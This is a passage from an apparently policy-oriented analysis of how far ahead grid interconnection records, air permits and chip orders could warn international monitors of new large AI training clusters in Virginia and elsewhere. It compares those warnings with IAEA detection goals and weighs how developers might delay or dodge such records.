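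There are no dated cases for the faster procedures yet, so the second estimate comes from the earlier hypothetical example of non-firm service. It is 18 months, or 21 if the chips are installed after the power arrives. A faster study alone would leave about 34 months in Virginia.

The shortest warnings would come where a substation already exists. Dominion's 2025 plan has four projects that add or upgrade transformers at existing or already planned substations to serve growing demand. The time from need meeting to expected service is 10 months at Trabue, 22 at Lost City, 30 at Cloverhill and 36 at Enon. These dates mostly reflect what customers requested, so Dominion might have been able to work faster. At Trabue, power could arrive before the building is finished. A developer who started on bare ground on the day of the need meeting would need at least 16 months, while one who converted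 an existing building might need four to eight.

Turbines can make the warning negative by letting training start before the grid request is approved, as happened at Colossus 1 by three to four months. The warning from air permits varies more. The permit for Colossus 2's power plant came five months after the first large cluster was running, while the permit for Amazon's Texas plant came seven months before the construction permits. If Amazon's first building then took 16 months, as at Abilene, its air permit would give about 23 months of warning. The 28-month difference between the two depends mainly on whether the regulator makes the developer wait for a permit.

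In the last case, the owner of a 100 MW site replaces old equipment with new accelerators, and no new grid record appears. A monitor who could see chip orders would have about nine months of warning, and one who saw only deliveries would have about three.

| Case | Warning from public grid records | Warning from other records | What moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Virginia site over 100 MW | 40–43 months (range 26–66) | 45–57 months from the utility's own files | how soon the customer asks for power |
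| Site on a faster connection | 18–21 months in the example (range 10–37) | 24–27 months from the utility's own files | whether a nearby substation can take the load |
| Site with its own turbines | −4 to −3 months at Colossus 1, or no record | −5 to 23 months from an air permit | whether the regulator makes the developer wait for a permit |
| New chips in a powered building | no new record | 3–9 months from chip deliveries or orders | whether the monitor can see chip orders |

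The upper ends of the ranges for the two grid-connected cases include three months of installation. Each range runs from the shortest to the longest result from the documents and examples above. The ranges are not statistical intervals, and an unusual site could fall outside them.

### The first phase and the full-size cluster

These figures measure the time until power is first delivered. A larger cluster has to wait for the ramp schedule, so a monitor gets more warning of it. At Bristow, one of the Virginia substations listed earlier, the load should grow from 50 MW in April 2028 to 213 MW by the summer of 2029. Dominion doesn't give the load for the months in between, so the table assumes even growth until July 2029.

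| Cluster | Power needed | When Bristow could supply it | Warning from the need slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 15.3 MW | April 2028 | 44 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 153 MW | January 2029 | about 52 months |
| 139,000 H100s | 213 MW | July 2029 | 58 months |

The extra 8 to 14 months help only if the smaller cluster is harmless. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, a cluster on the first 50 MW could pass the limit within hours, so the monitor would have to treat April 2028 as the deadline.

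A limit of 10^27 operations would give inspectors more time. If the developer kept adding chips as its power supply grew, the run would pass that limit in mid-November 2028, about 200 days after the substation entered service. Inspectors who arrived three months late would find the run less than half finished. Baker and colleagues are describing this slower kind of violation when they define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

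A gradual ramp in load can also make a site look less urgent than it is. Centreport's substation starts at 4 MW, but if its load grew evenly to the 136 MW that Dominion expects in 2029, it could support 10,000 H100s about two months after opening.

### What the warning has to cover

The monitor has to notice the record and confirm what the site is for. Then a government or an international body has to decide on a response and carry it out. Nobody seems to have estimated how long this would take for an AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would follow, who would trigger it and whether it would deter anyone.

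Noticing new projects is the easy part of monitoring in Virginia. Dominion presents its projects at meetings held roughly once a month, so someone who read every set of slides would be at most a few weeks behind.

Confirming the site's purpose takes longer. The size of the load is a clue, since Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Power Hookups in Virginia* (2024) reports that almost all loads above 100 MW in Dominion's territory are data centers, but any of them might hold ordinary servers instead of AI chips. Satellite images can help once the building is up. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

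The decision depends on who has to agree. Scher and colleagues would give it to an executive council that starts with only two members, the US and China, and they want to require the consent of only a few parties. Their draft's enforcement tools range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a project directly. Sanctions work slowly, while a utility with remote disconnection equipment could cut a site's grid power almost at once.

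As an illustration, suppose the four steps take a year:

- one month to notice the slide
- three months to match it with land sales and permits, and to visit the site
- two months to decide
- six months of diplomatic pressure before anyone cuts the power

The typical Virginia site would leave the monitor 28 months to spare, and the faster connection would leave about six. The 10-month wait at Trabue would be two months too short. With turbines, the margin depends on the permit. A plant like Amazon's would leave 11 months, and one like xAI's would leave none. New chips in a building that already has power would give too little warning, even if the monitor saw the order on the day the developer placed it.

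The Virginia result assumes the deciding body would act on paperwork. If it insisted on seeing a nearly finished AI data center first, most of the 40 months would be useless. Epoch AI's records suggest a building starts running five to eight months after its roof is finished, and chillers may arrive later still. The last two steps take eight months in the example, so even a body that decided from satellite images of the new roof would barely finish in time. The body could use the early months better by asking the owner to explain the site soon after the need slide, because a refusal or a false answer would give it something to act on before the building exists.

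### How nuclear inspectors define "timely"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons, and it has had numerical goals for this since the late 1970s. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group proposed provisional numerical guidelines for planning inspections in 1977. They covered how much material matters, how soon inspectors should detect its removal, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they might raise a false alarm.

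The IAEA decides how often inspectors visit using time goals of one month, three months or one year, depending on how close the material is to being usable in a bomb. It can use longer goals in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The table compares the time goals with the IAEA's estimates of how long a state would need to make the metal parts of a weapon, and gives a rough AI counterpart for each.

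| Nuclear material | Time to make bomb parts | IAEA detection goal | Rough AI counterpart | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | a working cluster of 10,000 H100s, for a run of 10^24 operations | a little over a day |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | tens of thousands of chips delivered to a powered hall | about 3 months |
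| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year | an existing building that a developer has begun to convert | 4–8 months |

The comparison can help decide how often to check a site. The IAEA looks more often at material that is closer to a weapon, and an AI inspectorate could likewise visit a powered hall every month and a cleared field once a year. The IAEA's estimates also assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs for a weapon, just as a cautious monitor would assume that the developer already owns the chips.

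The goals, however, limit how long a diversion may go unnoticed after it happens, and do not measure advance notice. A state could turn diverted metal into bomb parts in 10 days, and inspectors who met their one-month goal might find out 20 days later. Cochran calls this mismatch puzzling. He also argues that a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state, or even for the IAEA's staff to write a report and its board to pass it to the UN Security Council. He adds that inspections are less frequent than the goals require because the agency lacks resources and member states resist.

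Cochran's complaint is an argument for using grid records to monitor large new sites, because a warning of 18 or 40 months leaves time for slow diplomacy, which a one-month goal doesn't. For a cluster that is already running, AI inspectors would be worse off than nuclear inspectors if the limit were 10^24 operations, since dozens of runs could start and finish between monthly visits.

The IAEA's time goals also concern declared material at known facilities, where inspectors can count it, whereas a grid-records monitor is looking for an undeclared facility. The closer nuclear parallel is a secret plant, and build times there are similar to xAI's. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study that found a quickly built plant for extracting plutonium could be running four to six months after construction began, and could produce about two bombs' worth a week later.

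Electricity use is a much better clue to an AI cluster than to a secret enrichment plant. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant would probably need less than 100 kilowatts to make 25 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium a year, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 150 times as much power.

That advantage may not last, because the amount of computing that matters is likely to fall. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with the same number of operations become more capable as algorithms and data improve. Their draft would already prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would draw about 24 kilowatts, far too little to trigger a grid study, so grid records could not help enforce that rule.

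The IAEA requires a state to give preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. An agreement on AI could usefully require the same for data centers above a certain size. Monitors would then learn about a site before the developer sent its load letter, which in Virginia would add at least 5 to 14 months to the warning. Failing to report a site would also be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model there.

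### Are grid records worth relying on?

The 18 Virginia need slides came from nine meetings over 20 months, and anyone can open them online. Other years' plans contain more projects from the same period, but one person could probably keep up. No other public record of a large new site in Virginia is likely to give its approximate size and location so far ahead and with so little effort.

Reading the slides would mostly catch honest developers, whom an inspectorate would hear from anyway. But it would also take away the easiest option for a state hiding a cluster, a large new grid connection. The state would instead have to find turbines when manufacturers are sold out for years, give up scale by using several sites under 50 MW, or use an old factory or another building that already has power. There are a limited number of these buildings, and inspectors could list them in advance.

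The most common complaint about these records is that they produce false alarms. JoJack (2026), in *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*, reports that data centers have asked Dominion for about 70,000 MW, nearly three times its record load of 24,678 MW. Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, put data centers' actual demand in 2025 at 4,200 MW, about a seventeenth of the requests. He noted that requests kept rising while Dominion's own forecast stayed stable, so a jump in requests is weak evidence of a coming jump in load.

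But a monitor doesn't have to investigate all 70 GW. Most of it is at an early stage, and Dominion releases it into the public process slowly. News From The States reports that Dominion considers about 10 requests above 100 MW at a time and caps each project at 300 MW. According to Blackwell's slides, 7 of Dominion's 54 data center customers accounted for 72% of demand in 2025. If those seven declared their sites, inspectors could concentrate on the other 47 and on newcomers, though they would need to get the customers' names from Dominion.

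The lack of grid records during the fastest builds is a more serious problem than false alarms, because hiring more inspectors doesn't solve it. The missing records can still be a clue. If satellite images show a large building with rows of chillers and the utility has no matching request, the site probably has its own generators, and inspectors should go there first. This works only if someone is already searching the images, and it may give only a few months of warning. Grid records are therefore a reasonable way to find large, ordinary projects early, but a poor way to show that no secret cluster exists.

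### Filing early to hold an option

Some developers request a grid connection before they know whether they will build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why a company may prefer to increase its computing tenfold at a time and decide after each stage whether to continue. Such a company has a reason to reserve a large connection for a stage it may never reach. This is cheap in Virginia, where the initial deposit is $250,000.

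Early filing gives a monitor a longer but less useful warning. In an invented example, a developer's need slide appears in October 2027 and the utility energizes the substation 40 months later, in February 2031. The developer leaves the hall empty until June 2032, installs the chips in three months and starts training in September, which makes the warning 59 months from the slide. By 2032, though, the monitor may have stopped tracking the site after several visits to an empty building, and the only new sign is the delivery of chips three months before training.

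A site like this starts as the first case in the table and ends as the last one. The monitor would have to keep tracking it after energization and look for changes in its load. A hall of 100 MW or more that has power but draws almost none is worth visiting regularly, because the owner can fill it faster than diplomats can respond.

### Filing late to avoid notice

A developer that built first and filed later to attract less attention wouldn't shorten the monitor's warning if the grid were its only source of power. Filing a year later would delay both the slide and the substation by a year, so the monitor would still have about 40 months. The developer would also be paying for a finished building that it couldn't use until the substation was ready.

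A developer can file its grid request late if it has turbines to run on in the meantime. The monitor would then find the cluster through the request, possibly years after training began. A developer can also avoid the wait, and often the need slide, by requesting several connections just below 50 MW. Four 40 MW sites could together run about 105,000 H100s, if the developer could train across them.

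Filing on time under a misleading description may be easier than filing late. The slides that list Sky Lark as a data center campus also list West Creek, a planned substation in Goochland County for a 100 MW "industrial load", with power requested for January 2029. There's no reason to doubt that description, but the slide gives no evidence for it. Because nearly all loads of that size in Dominion's territory are data centers, an unexplained factory there would be worth checking. In a region with many smelters and steel mills, the same description would stand out much less.
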